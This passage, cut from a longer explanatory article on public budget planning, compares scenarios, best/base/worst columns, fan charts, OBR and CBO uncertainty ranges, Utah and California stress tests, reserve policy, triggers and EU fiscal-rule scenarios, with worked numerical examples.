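2. "Efficiencies" also limits hiring and delays capital spending.
3. "Growth" adds 125 more new students a year and a gradual improvement in the share who stay.
4. "Government funding" adds a larger operating grant from 2027.

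The sequence clearly shows trustees what it would take to balance the budget, but the university doesn't control every step. It can limit hiring by itself, but it can only try to attract students, and the province decides whether to give the grant. Because each scenario includes all the earlier ones, the set also can't show how the university would fare if the grant came but the students did not.

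More seriously, enrolment does not fall in any of the four scenarios. Ontario Tech had some reason for confidence, since it later reported beating its enrolment targets in each of the previous five years, which helped it avoid the deficits it had forecast. The province has since announced more money for universities (University Affairs, *Ontario unis avoid fiscal abyss, still anticipate cuts*). But a university that depends on growth still needs to know what happens without it. Wheatcroft and colleagues suggest asking an outsider to write the scenarios, because planners tend to choose ones they already know they can handle.

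*Three-Scenario Framework*, Kim McClelland and Glenn Gustafson's guide for charter schools in Colorado, instead sets its three cases mainly by the level of enrolment. Charter schools are publicly funded but independently run.

| | Base | Conservative | Downside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Most realistic count | 95% of plan | 90% of plan |
| Funding | As the legislature adopted it | No new discretionary revenue | Possible cut or late payment |
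| Costs | Known and contracted increases | High end of the expected range | High end, plus one unbudgeted event |
| Use | The official budget | Choosing what to defer or freeze | Checking that the school stays solvent |

Their first rule is to change only the assumptions and "never the formulas", so that any difference between the columns comes from the assumptions. They also state what each column is for, which is better than leaving the board to work out how to use three totals. The fixed percentages aren't tied to a particular cause, but that matters less for a school, whose income depends mostly on pupil numbers, than it would for a university. If the invented university changed only enrolment, the 95 per cent column would show a deficit of $4 million and the 90 per cent column $10 million. The recession scenario has the same 90 per cent enrolment and a deficit of $16.24 million.

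Scenario names affect how people use the results. "Severe shock" and "orderly recovery" describe roughly what happens, while "pessimistic" shows only that the outcome is bad. Calling a scenario "central" can lead people to treat it as a forecast, as the OBR itself has done with its central scenario from July 2020. For the university, "regional recession, no response" is clumsy but hard to misunderstand.

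### Best, base and worst columns

Many budget spreadsheets have one column that sets every line to its best value, one to its most likely and one to its worst. These columns are quick to build, and a worst case that balances is reassuring, but one that shows a deficit is hard to interpret.

A worst-case column using the plausible adverse changes from the university's sensitivity table would show a deficit of about $15.3 million, close to the $16.24 million in the downturn scenario. But the column is not based on an account of why these changes would happen together. Grants and student numbers fall, as they might in a recession, while suppliers' prices rise faster than expected, which is more likely in a boom.

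The column is also more extreme than any of the values in it. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* makes this point about risk estimates that multiply several independent inputs. If an analyst sets every input at, say, its 90th percentile, the result lies at a higher percentile than the 90th, and the gap grows with the number of inputs. The same thing happens when a budget adds up its lines. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of each of the university's six adverse changes being at least as large as the table assumes, and that the errors are independent and normally distributed. The six costs add up to $17.3 million. But independent errors partly cancel out, so their combined spread is the square root of the sum of their squares:

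√(6.0² + 3.6² + 2.4² + 2.0² + 2.0² + 1.3²) ≈ $8.0 million

A one-in-ten bad year would therefore cost the university about $8 million, for a deficit of $6 million. A loss of $17.3 million would happen about once in 350 years. If instead all six errors always moved together, the same loss would happen once in ten years. The actual frequency is somewhere in between, but it can't be estimated from the column, which was built without deciding which assumptions move together. Whether a scenario should have a probability is a separate question, but a board that holds reserves against a worst case should at least know whether it is rare or common.

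The middle column can be wrong as well. An example on PetroWiki, an online reference for petroleum engineers, has ten items that each cost between 100 and 350, with 200 the most likely. Adding the most likely values gives 2,000. But each item can cost up to 150 more than its most likely value and only up to 100 less, so with the example's triangular distribution the average cost per item is about 217 and the expected total is about 2,167. If the ten costs are independent, the chance of spending 2,000 or less is only about 15 per cent. Public budgets often have lines like this. A building project, for example, can easily cost 75 per cent more than planned but rarely costs 75 per cent less. If the middle column uses the most likely value on every such line, the institution should expect to overspend.

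## Putting probabilities on the range

A budget office can estimate how often bad years come by measuring how far its past forecasts were from the actual results, without deciding what would cause the next bad year. It usually presents the estimates as a fan chart.

### From past errors to the chance of balancing

Suppose the invented university's finance office looks up its last ten budget forecasts and subtracts each one from the recorded balance. Scaled to the size of today's budget, the errors in millions of dollars, from worst to best, are:

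−14, −7, −4, −3, −1, +1, +2, +3, +5, +7

The office then adds each error to this year's forecast surplus of $2 million, which gives ten possible results from −$12 million to +$9 million. Six of the ten are above zero, which suggests a 60 per cent chance of avoiding a deficit. Removing the two worst and two best results leaves a band from −$2 million to +$5 million, with a 60 per cent chance of containing the outcome. Removing only the worst and the best gives an 80 per cent band from −$5 million to +$7 million. Forecasts made two and three years ahead usually have larger errors, so their bands are wider and the chart fans out.

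Ten errors can only give probabilities in steps of ten points, so offices usually fit a smooth curve. The simplest is the normal distribution, centred on the forecast. Its width is the typical error, which the office finds by squaring the errors, averaging them and taking the square root. Here that is $6.0 million. The chance of meeting the target then depends on one ratio:

Number of typical errors between forecast and target = margin ÷ typical error

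A $2 million margin is a third of a typical error, and 63 per cent of a normal curve lies above that point.

| Forecast surplus | Chance of avoiding a deficit |
|---|---|
| $0 | 50% |
| $2.0m | 63% |
| $5.0m | 80% |
| $7.7m | 90% |

The normal curve is symmetrical, but the university's worst miss was twice as large as its best. Official forecasts of the UK economy have the same bias, because recessions are hard to foresee and move growth further from its average than booms do. *Evaluating forecast uncertainty with stochastic simulations* (Steel, 2021) explains how the OBR allowed for this in its early fan charts. Using errors in official growth forecasts since 1988, the OBR joined halves of two normal curves with the same peak but different widths. It then lined up the median with its central forecast and drew four bands on each side, each with a 10 per cent chance. One outcome in five should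 therefore fall outside the fan.

### Ten thousand simulated futures

A few decades of forecasts contain few large shocks, so the OBR now uses stochastic simulation for its main target. The method has five steps.

1. The OBR estimates equations that link economic growth, inflation, interest rates and the budget balance before interest. Each variable depends on its own recent values and those of the others. The data are quarterly and start in the mid-1950s.
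2. The equations never fit exactly. For every past quarter, the OBR records the amounts they failed to explain, and treats these as that quarter's shocks.
3. Starting from the present, a computer picks a past quarter at random, applies all of its shocks together and works out the next quarter from the equations. It repeats this to the end of the forecast. If high inflation and weak growth arrived together in the original quarter, they also arrive together in the simulation.
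4. The computer produces thousands of such futures, 10,000 in Steel's paper. It also varies the equations slightly each time, since the estimates behind them are uncertain.
5. The OBR shifts the whole set so that the median matches its central forecast, then counts the share of futures in which the government meets its target.

To simulate debt, the OBR adds an accounting rule:

Debt ratio = last year's ratio × (1 + interest rate) ÷ [(1 + inflation) × (1 + real growth)] + deficit before interest + other changes

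If debt starts at 95 per cent of GDP, with interest at 4 per cent, inflation at 2, growth at 1.5 and no deficit before interest, it ends the year at 95.4 per cent. If output instead falls by 2 per cent and the deficit before interest is 4 per cent of GDP, debt ends the year at 102.8 per cent, and the next year starts from there. Because forecast errors accumulate, the range for debt widens quickly. In October 2021, the OBR's 80 per cent range for debt was 26 per cent of GDP wide for 2022-23 and 92 per cent wide for 2026-27.

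Steel describes simulation as an extension of the scenario method. Each simulated future is a scenario in that its assumptions move together, although nobody chose an event to start it. With thousands of them, forecasters can estimate the chance of meeting two targets at once. In October 2021 the central forecast showed the government meeting both its day-to-day budget target and its debt target. It met the budget target in 61 per cent of the simulations and the debt target in 54 per cent, but it met both in only 40 per cent.

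### The chance of meeting the UK target

In October 2026, the OBR put the chance of a day-to-day surplus in 2029-30 at 56 per cent, down from 59 per cent in November 2025. The target year was closer, which narrowed the range and on its own would have raised the chance, but the fall in the margin had a larger effect.

| Forecast surplus in 2029-30 | Chance of meeting the target |
|---|---|
| £14.5 billion (actual forecast) | 56% |
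| About £25 billion | 60% |
| About £50 billion | 70% |

The OBR's 60 per cent range runs from a deficit of 2.0 per cent of GDP, about £70 billion, to a surplus of 2.8 per cent, about £100 billion. The university's formula closely reproduces these figures if the typical error is about £96 billion, more than six times the margin. Each extra percentage point of probability then costs around £2.5 billion a year. The planned rises in fuel duty, worth £4.3 billion, add less than two points, and a Chancellor who wanted a 70 per cent chance would need about £35 billion in tax rises or spending cuts.

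The government passes the legal test if it is more likely than not to meet its target. Since the central forecast is also the median, any forecast surplus passes, whether £1 billion or £50 billion. The OBR's *PSNB fan charts*, an early explanation of its method, confirmed that the shape of the fan made no difference to this judgement. (PSNB is public sector net borrowing.) The probability is useful because it shows when a government has passed with little better than an even chance of meeting its target.

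The simulated range may be too wide. It implies that half of outcomes will be within about £65 billion of the forecast, whereas the median error in the OBR's three-year-ahead forecasts of borrowing has been £34 billion. A normal curve with that median error would put the chance of meeting the target at 61 per cent. But borrowing since the pandemic has repeatedly exceeded the OBR's forecasts, so the errors have not been evenly balanced. The simulations also include the average past response of governments to events, while the central forecast assumes that ministers will carry out their stated plans. If ministers delay tax rises again, the true chance is lower than either figure.

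The chance of meeting the separate debt target was 54 per cent. If the two targets were linked as closely as the pair in 2021, the chance of meeting both would be a little under 40 per cent.

### Whether past errors represent future ones

Every method so far assumes that the future will resemble the period that supplied the errors. The OBR says its borrowing fans show the uncertainty someone would expect if they believed this, "rightly or wrongly". The choice of period can change the estimated uncertainty a good deal. If the university left out its $14 million miss because a pandemic caused it, the typical error would fall to $4.3 million and the chance of avoiding a deficit would rise from 63 to 68 per cent. Steel notes that shocks from 1993 to 2006, an unusually calm period, would produce much narrower fans than the full record.

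The OBR based the fan chart for its March 2023 inflation forecast on errors made since 2003, when inflation had mostly been low and stable. *Presenting uncertainty in our forecasts*, a 2024 OBR review, acknowledged that inflation in 2023 was 7.3 per cent, outside the chart's 80 per cent band. The OBR had warned at the time that the fan probably understated the uncertainty, but it did not widen the bands.

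A longer record helps with rare shocks, but it still averages over calm and turbulent times. The October 2026 inflation fan chart shows a one-in-five chance that inflation will be at least a point above the central forecast in 2027. In the OBR's severe energy shock scenario, inflation peaks about 2¼ points above that forecast. If the gap averaged two points over the year, a normal curve fitted to the fan would give about a one-in-twenty chance of an outcome at least that bad. But options prices implied a roughly one-in-six chance that oil and gas prices would exceed the levels at which the scenario starts. Some of the difference arises because the OBR made the shock last longer than traders expected. The rest is probably because the fan doesn't reflect how volatile energy markets were when the OBR drew it.

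### CBO's two-thirds ranges

CBO describes the uncertainty in its economic forecast with ranges that have about a two-thirds chance of containing the outcome. These are the ranges for 2026 in CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026):

| | Two-thirds range for 2026 |
|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | 0.5% to 3.9% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% to 5.4% |
| Inflation (consumer spending prices) | 1.7% to 3.7% |
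| Interest rate on ten-year government bonds | 3.5% to 4.8% |

CBO also summarises its record with a "two-thirds spread". Its staff discard the largest sixth and the smallest sixth of past errors and report the range of the rest (CBO, 2023), much as the university did with its ten results.

CBO's headline figures for the budget itself are single numbers, such as the $1.9 trillion deficit for 2026, and readers have to look elsewhere for the uncertainty. In 2019 CBO estimated a two-thirds chance that the deficit would differ from its baseline by no more than 1.1 per cent of GDP the following year and 1.9 per cent four years after that, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *CBO's Report on Errors in Its Projections* (2019). At the economy's 2026 size, those margins are roughly $350 billion and $600 billion either way. An earlier CBO publication did include a fan chart for the deficit,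 with a shaded 90 per cent range derived from 25 baselines published between 1981 and 2006.

These ranges are narrower than the uncertainty a member of Congress faces, because CBO measures its errors after removing the estimated effect of laws passed since the projection. They show how wrong the baseline might be if Congress passed no new laws. CBO does count the effects of presidential decisions as errors. In January 2025 it projected $76 billion of customs duties for the fiscal year, and the government collected $195 billion after the administration raised tariffs. The deficit was $101 billion smaller than projected, but with customs duties excluded it was $13 billion larger, according to CBO (2026).

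Large misses are also more common than a normal curve would suggest. CBO found that the typical error in its year-ahead deficit projections up to 2018, calculated in the same way as the university's, was 1.3 per cent of GDP. For 2023, it projected a deficit of $1.0 trillion and the outcome was twice that, a miss of 3.9 per cent of GDP, or three times the typical error. A normal curve would produce a miss that large about once in 370 years, and CBO's record goes back only four decades. CBO also found that its errors were much larger for projections made near the start of a recession, when Congress most needs to know the range.

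CBO's cost estimate for a bill gives a specific amount and no range, according to a CBO summary reproduced in Criminal Law Library Blog's *CBO Explains Common Sources of Uncertainty in Cost Estimates for Legislation* (2025). A single figure suits budget rules that compare a bill with a limit, but two bills with the same estimated cost can carry very different risks.

### The dispute over giving scenarios probabilities

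Most scenarios come without probabilities, and scenario planners and forecasters disagree about whether to add them.

The school of scenario planning that developed around Shell generally refuses to assign probabilities to scenarios. Its practitioners call their approach "intuitive logics", because they build scenarios by reasoning about causes rather than using a statistical model. They argue that a detailed story has almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, for example that the university's enrolment will fall by exactly 10 per cent in the same year that net tuition falls by exactly 3 per cent and the grant by exactly 5. They also worry that managers who are told one scenario has a 60 per cent chance will plan for that one and forget the others, which would turn the exercise back into a forecast. And for a new kind of event, there may be no record from which to work out a probability.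 Steel, writing from inside a budget office, makes a similar point about the OBR's scenarios, and adds that they take too much work for the office to produce enough of them to cover the range.

Forecasters reply that anyone who spends money because of a scenario has already made a judgement about its probability. Suppose the university could pay $1 million a year for contracts that would let it cut costs by $10 million in a recession. This is worth doing, on average, if the chance of a recession is above one in ten a year:

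Break-even probability = annual cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

A board that pays has implicitly decided that the chance is higher than that. If nobody states the number, nobody can challenge it or later check whether such judgements were any good. Readers may also supply their own probability, and experiments suggest that vivid detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. In its 2024 review, the OBR concluded that its inflation scenarios should have been more extreme. That criticism is hard to apply to the next scenario unless the OBR says roughly how rare an event the scenario is meant to represent.

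Both sides have a point, but they are mostly talking about different things. An event within a scenario can have a useful probability even though the full story does not. For example, enrolment will either fall below 9,600 next autumn or not, so the registrar can estimate the chance from past forecasting errors and later be held to the estimate. The break-even formula makes this easier, since the board only has to agree on whether the chance is above or below one in ten.

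The OBR's energy scenarios are a hybrid of this kind. The starting prices have a rough probability, but the later steps rest on the OBR's judgement, so the OBR could not apply the one-in-six probability to borrowing. Another hybrid starts from simulations, such as California's for revenue, and picks out individual futures to examine in detail.

Analysts can also compare a finished scenario with the fan, but this is less reliable than it looks. The university's recession scenario worsens the balance by $18.24 million, about three times the typical forecast error. On a normal curve, a result that bad would occur about once in 800 years. But the university missed its forecast by $14 million within the past ten years, so that estimate mostly reflects how badly the normal curve handles extremes. The comparison is also uneven because the scenario assumes that managers do nothing, while past results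 include whatever they did to limit the damage.

### The Bernanke review and the Bank of England

According to the Bank of England's *The Inflation Report projections*, the Bank published its inflation forecast from 1993 to 1996 with a shaded band on either side, as wide as the average error of the previous ten years. It then replaced the band with a fan chart, whose width and skew its policymakers could adjust to reflect their own view of the risks.

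In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, published a review of the Bank of England's forecasting, which the Bank had commissioned after failing to foresee the rise in inflation. He recommended that the Bank stop publishing fan charts, which he thought had weak foundations and conveyed little beyond the fact that the future was uncertain. He also recommended that it regularly publish alternative scenarios beside its central forecast. A scenario could show, for example, what would happen if wages grew faster than expected, and how the Bank might respond.

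The Bank has since moved in that direction. Its May 2025 report included two scenarios, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation. Its April 2026 report published formulas for how interest rates might respond to inflation, including the one the OBR borrowed for its energy scenarios. Publishing these formulas is an improvement, because an inflation scenario depends heavily on how the central bank responds.

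The Bank's fan charts were more accurate than the decision to drop them might suggest. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether outcomes fell inside the bands about as often as they should, and found that the inflation fans did fairly well and the growth fans less so. The researchers, who included Bank staff, agreed with part of Bernanke's criticism, since the charts had mixed past errors with judgement in a way outsiders could not separate. Their alternative method estimates the good and bad ends of the range directly from current conditions. When borrowing becomes harder, for instance, the bad outcomes it estimates for the near future get worse. This method beat the Bank's fans in some respects, especially at the extremes. It also addresses the main weakness of a fan that depends only on past errors, although it too relies on past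 data.

Budget offices have a stronger reason than central banks to keep their fan charts. UK law requires the OBR to judge whether the government is likely to meet a numerical target, and a handful of scenarios can't show that. After its 2024 review, the OBR decided to keep publishing fan charts, explore simulations for periods after unusual shocks, and make its scenarios more extreme.

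## Stress tests, reserves and contingency plans

A fan chart gives the chance of a shortfall. A legislature deciding how much to save also needs to know what the shortfall would consist of and which accounts it could draw on. A stress test supplies both:

Uncovered shortfall = lost revenue + added spending − usable reserves

The invented university has a deficit of $16.24 million in its recession scenario. With $10 million in reserve, it would have to find $6.24 million through cuts or new income. If the recession lasted two years, the same reserve would cover less than a third of the combined deficit. The result depends on how long the bad conditions last and which reserves the institution counts as usable. These two assumptions are also the most open to dispute in real stress tests.

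### Utah's severe recession

Utah ran its first budget stress test in 2016, adapting the tests that US law required of banks after the 2008 financial crisis. A 2018 law made the test a requirement every three years. In 2024 the legislature also required a separate test for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which the states and the federal government fund jointly. *FY 2026 Budget Stress Testing*, by the Utah Office of the Legislative Fiscal Analyst, is the latest full test. Legislators received it in December 2025, and it covers fiscal years 2026 to 2030.

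**Recession assumptions.** The office bought a baseline and three adverse scenarios from the forecasting firm Moody's Analytics. In the severe recession, a national downturn lasts five quarters, Utah's economy shrinks by 2 per cent in fiscal 2027, unemployment reaches 6.9 per cent and retail sales fall for two years. The estimated chance that the economy does worse than this is 4 per cent.

To estimate lost revenue, the office forecasts each tax from its own drivers, such as retail sales for the sales tax and personal income for the income tax. It runs the forecast once with the baseline economy and once with the recession, then takes the difference. Revenue is about $1.6 billion a year below the baseline for two years, and $6.6 billion below it over the full five years. Income taxes account for about three-quarters of the loss, because investment gains and company profits fall much further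 than wages.

**Added spending.** More people qualify for Medicaid in a recession. The extra cost to the state is the number of new members multiplied by the cost per member and the state's share of that cost. Utah pays about 37 per cent for traditional Medicaid but only 10 per cent for adults covered under the state's expansion of the programme. If 10,000 more people enrolled at a hypothetical cost of $6,000 a year each, Utah would pay about $22 million if they all joined traditional Medicaid, or $6 million if they all joined the expansion group. Medicaid makes up most of the $0.9 billion in added spending.

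**Comparison with reserves.** The total is $7.5 billion. The office counts $11.1 billion over the five years in "buffers", its term for money that could offset that total.

| Scenario | Lost revenue | Added spending | Total | Share of buffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate recession | $4.2bn | $0.4bn | $4.6bn | 42% |
| Severe recession | $6.6bn | $0.9bn | $7.5bn | 68% |
| Stagflation (recession with high inflation) | $3.4bn | $0.9bn | $4.3bn | 38% |

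Stagflation costs the budget least because higher prices and wages bring in more tax, which offsets part of the damage from the recession.

The office also corrected a mistake in its earlier tests, which held baseline revenue flat for the final three years while letting the recession forecast change. Suppose revenue would normally grow from $10 billion to $11 billion over those years, and a recession left it at $10.2 billion. The old method would have recorded a gain of $0.2 billion instead of a loss of $0.8 billion. An earlier test put the largest five-year shortfall at $5.6 billion, according to the Utah budget article *too blessed to be stressed*. The rise to $7.5 billion therefore reflects the corrected method as well as any increase in risk.

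### What Utah counts as a buffer

| Ease of access | Five-year total | Main items |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | $0.9bn | Cash for buildings that the state could borrow for instead; two Medicaid accounts |
| Moderately easy | $3.5bn | A school stabilisation account; money that agencies carry over from year to year |
| Somewhat difficult | $5.5bn | Half of the sales tax set aside for transport; water loan funds; building maintenance |
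| Difficult | $1.3bn | The formal rainy day funds and a disaster account |

The formal rainy day funds and the disaster account would cover only 17 per cent of the severe recession. Most of the remaining coverage is money the state would otherwise spend. After using the first two groups, Utah would still need about $3.2 billion from the third, where the largest item is $2.8 billion of transport money. A town whose road was postponed for five years might reasonably call that a cut. The office's conclusion that the buffers are "more than sufficient" is fair if legislators would rather delay construction than reduce schooling or health care, which is a decision about priorities. The transport money also comes from sales tax, which would fall in a recession, and the office excludes losses on earmarked sales tax from its total.

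Totals can also hide restrictions on individual accounts. In the office's *Medicaid Stress Testing 2025* (2025), the severe recession costs the programme $862 million over five years, and Utah has $449 million in accounts reserved for Medicaid. Most of that, $342 million, is in a fund for the expansion group, which would just cover that group's worst case of $323 million. Traditional Medicaid has the other $107 million to meet a cost of roughly $500 million. If the federal government also cut its share of traditional Medicaid to 50%, the cost would reach $2.1 billion. The legislature could draw on its other buffers, but that would leave less for everything else.

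Legislative economists responded to the 2025 results by recommending that the state rebalance its easy-to-reach and hard-to-reach buffers, according to *Passing Inspection*, another Utah budget article. The buffers had grown by nearly $2 billion in three years, but the share that was easy to use had shrunk.

### California's fifty-year simulations

California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, simulated thousands of possible fifty-year paths for state revenue in *Rethinking California's Reserve Policy* (2025), based on past growth and volatility. It measured how much of the shortfalls on each path the state's savings would cover. Unlike a test of one recession, this method does not assume that the reserve is full when a recession begins.

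To measure a shortfall, the office had to define the core services that the state would want to protect. It set their annual cost at average revenue over the three years before revenue starts to fall, and held that figure fixed. If revenue in those years were $100 billion, $104 billion and $108 billion, core services would cost $104 billion. If revenue then dropped to $95 billion and rose to $98 billion the next year, the shortfalls would be $9 billion and $6 billion, or $15 billion in all. The office acknowledges that any definition of core services is subjective.

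A $10 billion reserve would cover two-thirds of that recession. If an identical recession arrived a few years later, when the state had saved only another $3 billion, the reserve would cover $13 billion out of $30 billion over both recessions, or 43 per cent. Simulating several cycles therefore leads to a larger target than testing a single downturn.

The office judged each savings policy at the 90th percentile, meaning on a path worse than about nine in ten of the others. Under the rules in force at the time, the state stopped making compulsory deposits once its rainy day fund reached 10 per cent of General Fund taxes. (The General Fund pays for most state services.)

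| Policy | Share of shortfalls covered |
|---|---|
| Cap of 10% of General Fund taxes (rules in 2025) | 30% |
| Cap of 20% (the governor's proposal) | 50% |
| Cap rising to 50% by 2055 | 65% |
| Cap rising to 50%, with larger deposits in boom years | 75% |

One option was for the state to save any revenue above its long-run trend. It would calculate the trend by taking revenue from three years earlier and growing it at the 20-year average rate. With 5 per cent average growth and revenue of $200 billion three years ago, the trend would be about $231.5 billion. If the state collected $250 billion, it would save $18.5 billion.

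The office did not aim for full coverage because that would require impractically large savings on the more favourable paths. Even its own proposal could leave more than $100 billion in the fund, in today's terms, sometimes for decades. It suggested lending some of the money for housing and infrastructure, which would put it to use but make it harder to withdraw quickly. The amount to save also depends on the choice of the 90th percentile, and a legislature content with an even chance of success could save less. The simulations cannot determine how cautious a legislature should be.

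The office concluded that the cap was the main constraint, but by 2025 the cap had reduced deposits by only about $2 billion, because the fund had existed in that form for just a decade and had rarely been full. The deposit rules had limited savings more. California had surpluses of more than $100 billion across 2021-22 and 2022-23, but the rules required it to save only about $10 billion over a similar period. Better deposit rules would probably help more than a higher cap in a recession in the next few years, while a higher cap matters over several decades.

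In November 2026 voters approved a constitutional amendment that raised the cap to 20 per cent (Yu, *Prop. 2*, 2026). According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 2* (2026), the amendment also requires larger deposits when taxes on investment gains are very high, and extends compulsory extra debt payments from 2030 to 2040. The 50 per cent coverage estimate assumed that the debt money would go into the reserve after 2029-30, so it no longer matches the law exactly. The larger deposits should raise the figure, and the longer debt payments should lower it.

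Two weeks after the vote, the California Legislative Analyst's Office published a stress scenario in *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026). The office believes that enthusiasm for AI has driven share prices into a speculative bubble, and California depends heavily on income tax from investors. In the scenario, the stock market peaks at the end of 2026 and crashes during 2027. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, reported that annual deficits would then exceed $30 billion and reach $35 billion by 2028-29. The state's general reserves of about $20 billion would not cover one year of such deficits.

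The office also lowered its main revenue forecast below what recent tax collections suggested, though not to the level a crash would cause. A legislature that budgets on the lower figure commits less money to permanent programmes, so it gains some protection without voting for a larger reserve. However, this deliberate caution makes the forecast harder to compare with actual revenue. The office acknowledges this and recommends saving any revenue above the forecast.

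In May 2026 the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) warned that a repeat of the dot-com crash could cut revenue by $100 billion, and it called for an extra $20 billion deposit into reserves, as California Globe reported. Instead, the 2026-27 budget reduced the previous year's deposits by a further $5.4 billion, according to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget*, a critical summary by the minority party. In *California's fiscal health*, the public finance commentator Sisney (2026) accepts that an overhyped technology poses a risk but thinks the state's finances are perhaps the strongest in many years.

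### How many states use these analyses

The Pew Charitable Trusts counted 14 states that published a stress test between January 2018 and late 2023, and 15 that published a long-term budget assessment. By June 2025, at least three more states had published their first stress test and four their first assessment, but about half the states had still published neither. Minnesota, New Mexico and North Carolina routinely use stress tests to set the size of their reserves, the most direct link Pew reports between a scenario and a decision.

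The link between warnings and budget decisions was less direct in Colorado. In February 2025, legislative staff warned that continuing deficits would exhaust the state's reserves within five years. Lawmakers then closed a $1.2 billion gap, partly by ending free school meals for all pupils unless voters approved new funding. They had to balance the budget anyway, so the warning may have influenced which cuts they chose, or how permanent they made those cuts, more than whether they made any.

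In June 2026 the Pew Charitable Trusts published a survey of how states analyse slow changes in population, climate and technology. Researchers searched state websites for work that looked at least five years ahead and found 418 practices, including committees, plans and reports. Only 142, about a third, included any analysis of the effect on the budget, and 148 were one-off efforts. Six states (Colorado, Florida, Montana, New Mexico, Utah and Virginia) had a regular practice that focused on the budget and fed into budget decisions.

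The large total is a poor measure of preparation because it counts a climate plan that never estimates a cost the same as Florida's system, in which the legislature and the governor's office agree on forecasts that every agency must use. Some practices are also fragile. Kentucky closed its long-term policy research centre in 2010. Colorado's law requiring agencies to submit long-range financial plans expired in 2024, although the budget office still asks for them.

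### Triggers and agreed responses

A trigger commits an institution in advance to a response if conditions worsen. It needs a measured indicator, a threshold, an action and an owner who must carry it out. Like a signpost in Assumption-Based Planning, it relies on a warning sign that people can't dispute, but it also sets the response.

The invented university might agree that the personnel director will stop replacing staff who leave if the official October count shows fewer than 9,600 students. In the recession scenario the same freeze saved $3.9 million over a full year, but it saves only about $2.6 million if it starts in November and the financial year runs from July to June. The university could act in May, when new students accept their places, but acceptances are a less reliable guide than a count, so it would sometimes freeze recruitment unnecessarily.

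Two state triggers show how much the design matters.

| | Utah's Medicaid expansion | Withdrawals from California's rainy day fund |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Federal share of the programme's cost | Money the state expects to have this year or next |
| Threshold | Below 90% | Too little to match the largest of the last three budgets, adjusted for inflation and population |
| Action | The expansion programme ends | The state may suspend deposits or withdraw money |
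| Owner | None needed; the law ends it automatically | The governor declares an emergency and the legislature acts |

Utah's Medicaid expansion would end if the federal government cut its 90 per cent share of the funding. This trigger has not taken effect, but because of it, analysts left that share unchanged in the state's stress tests while testing cuts to the federal share of traditional Medicaid. The trigger limits the state's risk by shifting it to the people who would lose their health cover, and the buffers and shortfalls do not include their losses.

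California has a longer record with its trigger, which it used to withdraw reserves for 2020-21, based on a forecast of a large pandemic deficit that did not occur, and again for 2024-25. The California Legislative Analyst's Office found that the calculation can permit an emergency during a large surplus or prevent one during a deficit. Suppose the state spent $300 billion in a boom year, including $50 billion on one-off projects. Adding 3 per cent for inflation and population raises the threshold to $309 billion. If the state then expected to have $290 billion and its continuing services cost $250 billion, the governor could declare an emergency despite a $40 billion surplus. The governor can also declare one at any time in response to a disaster, so the threshold does little to restrain withdrawals. The office recommended abolishing the calculation but still requiring a declaration.

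Contingency plans are a weaker commitment because they list responses without fixing when to use them. Under another Utah law from 2024, state agencies must write a plan for losing any grant worth more than $2 million, and agencies that get more than a third of their budget from federal grants must do further planning, according to a presentation by Utah's budget director, DiCaro (2025). According to the Better Utah Institute, which tracks state bills, the legislature passed a measure in 2026 that sends the federal funding part of each stress test to a commission, which must review it but can choose whether to recommend anything.

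### Adverse scenarios in the EU's fiscal rules

The European Union uses scenarios to help set limits on national spending. Under rules adopted in 2024, a government with debt above 60 per cent of GDP or a deficit above 3 per cent agrees a path for spending over four years, or up to seven if it promises reforms and investment. The European Commission uses a debt sustainability analysis to work out a spending path that would leave debt falling, or below 60 per cent, over the following ten years without further measures.

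Debt must fall in the central projection and in three adverse scenarios. In the first, the budget balance is half a per cent of GDP weaker; in the second, the gap between interest rates and economic growth is one percentage point worse; in the third, interest rates rise temporarily. The Commission also runs random simulations, similar to the OBR's, in which debt must have at least a 70 per cent chance of being lower five years after the adjustment ends.

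Suppose a country has debt of 100 per cent of GDP, interest and growth are both 3 per cent, and the government runs a surplus before interest of 1 per cent of GDP. Debt falls by one point a year. If interest rates are one point higher, debt stays at 100 per cent, so the country fails that scenario. It has to plan a larger surplus because of this scenario, even though the central projection is satisfactory.

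The main objection is that whoever chooses the assumptions gains power over national budgets. If the Commission assumed growth half a percentage point lower, the same country would need a surplus about 0.5 per cent of GDP larger, or €10 billion a year for a €2 trillion economy. The choice of growth rate would then be as contentious as the US Senate's choice of baseline in 2025. Critics also doubt the Commission's assumption that spending cuts slow the economy for only a few years. If the damage lasts longer, the cuts reduce debt by less than the Commission predicts.

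Germany argued that such a method left too much to negotiation and modelling, and pressed for fixed minimums, which the final rules include. Debt above 90 per cent of GDP must fall by an average of one percentage point a year, and debt between 60 and 90 per cent by half a point. Where a fixed minimum is stricter than the scenarios, the scenarios make no difference. Fixed numbers are easier to check, but they make no allowance for a country's circumstances, which the analysis was meant to take into account.

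Legally binding rules don't guarantee compliance either. In 2025 the EU allowed governments to exceed their spending paths by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP for defence, for up to four years, and more than a dozen took up the offer. But a government needs permission to depart from its path, whereas California's legislature could ignore a recommendation to save $20 billion.

### Did tested reserves reduce later cuts?

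Reserves postpone cuts. Utah drew its general and education reserves down from $418.5 million to $209.3 million between 2009 and 2010 to help balance its budget, according to Route Fifty's *Utah Turns to Budget 'Stress Tests' to Help Prepare for Future Downturns* (2016). That was years before the state's first stress test, so it is evidence only for saving. The economists Russell Sobel and Randall Holcombe, who compared states in the 1990-91 recession, found that having a rainy day fund made little difference by itself, but states that had to make deposits under a fixed rule suffered less. Their result favours rules that force saving in good years, which a stress test can inform but cannot replace.

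It is harder to tell whether stress testing leads states to hold larger reserves than they otherwise would. The strongest evidence that it does comes from Minnesota, New Mexico and North Carolina, which base their reserve levels on the tests. The evidence from California is weaker because the governor proposed the 20 per cent cap before the office published its simulations, and the office's 50 per cent target did not reach the ballot. States that choose to run stress tests may already have had legislators inclined to save, so a simple comparison with other states could exaggerate the benefit of testing.

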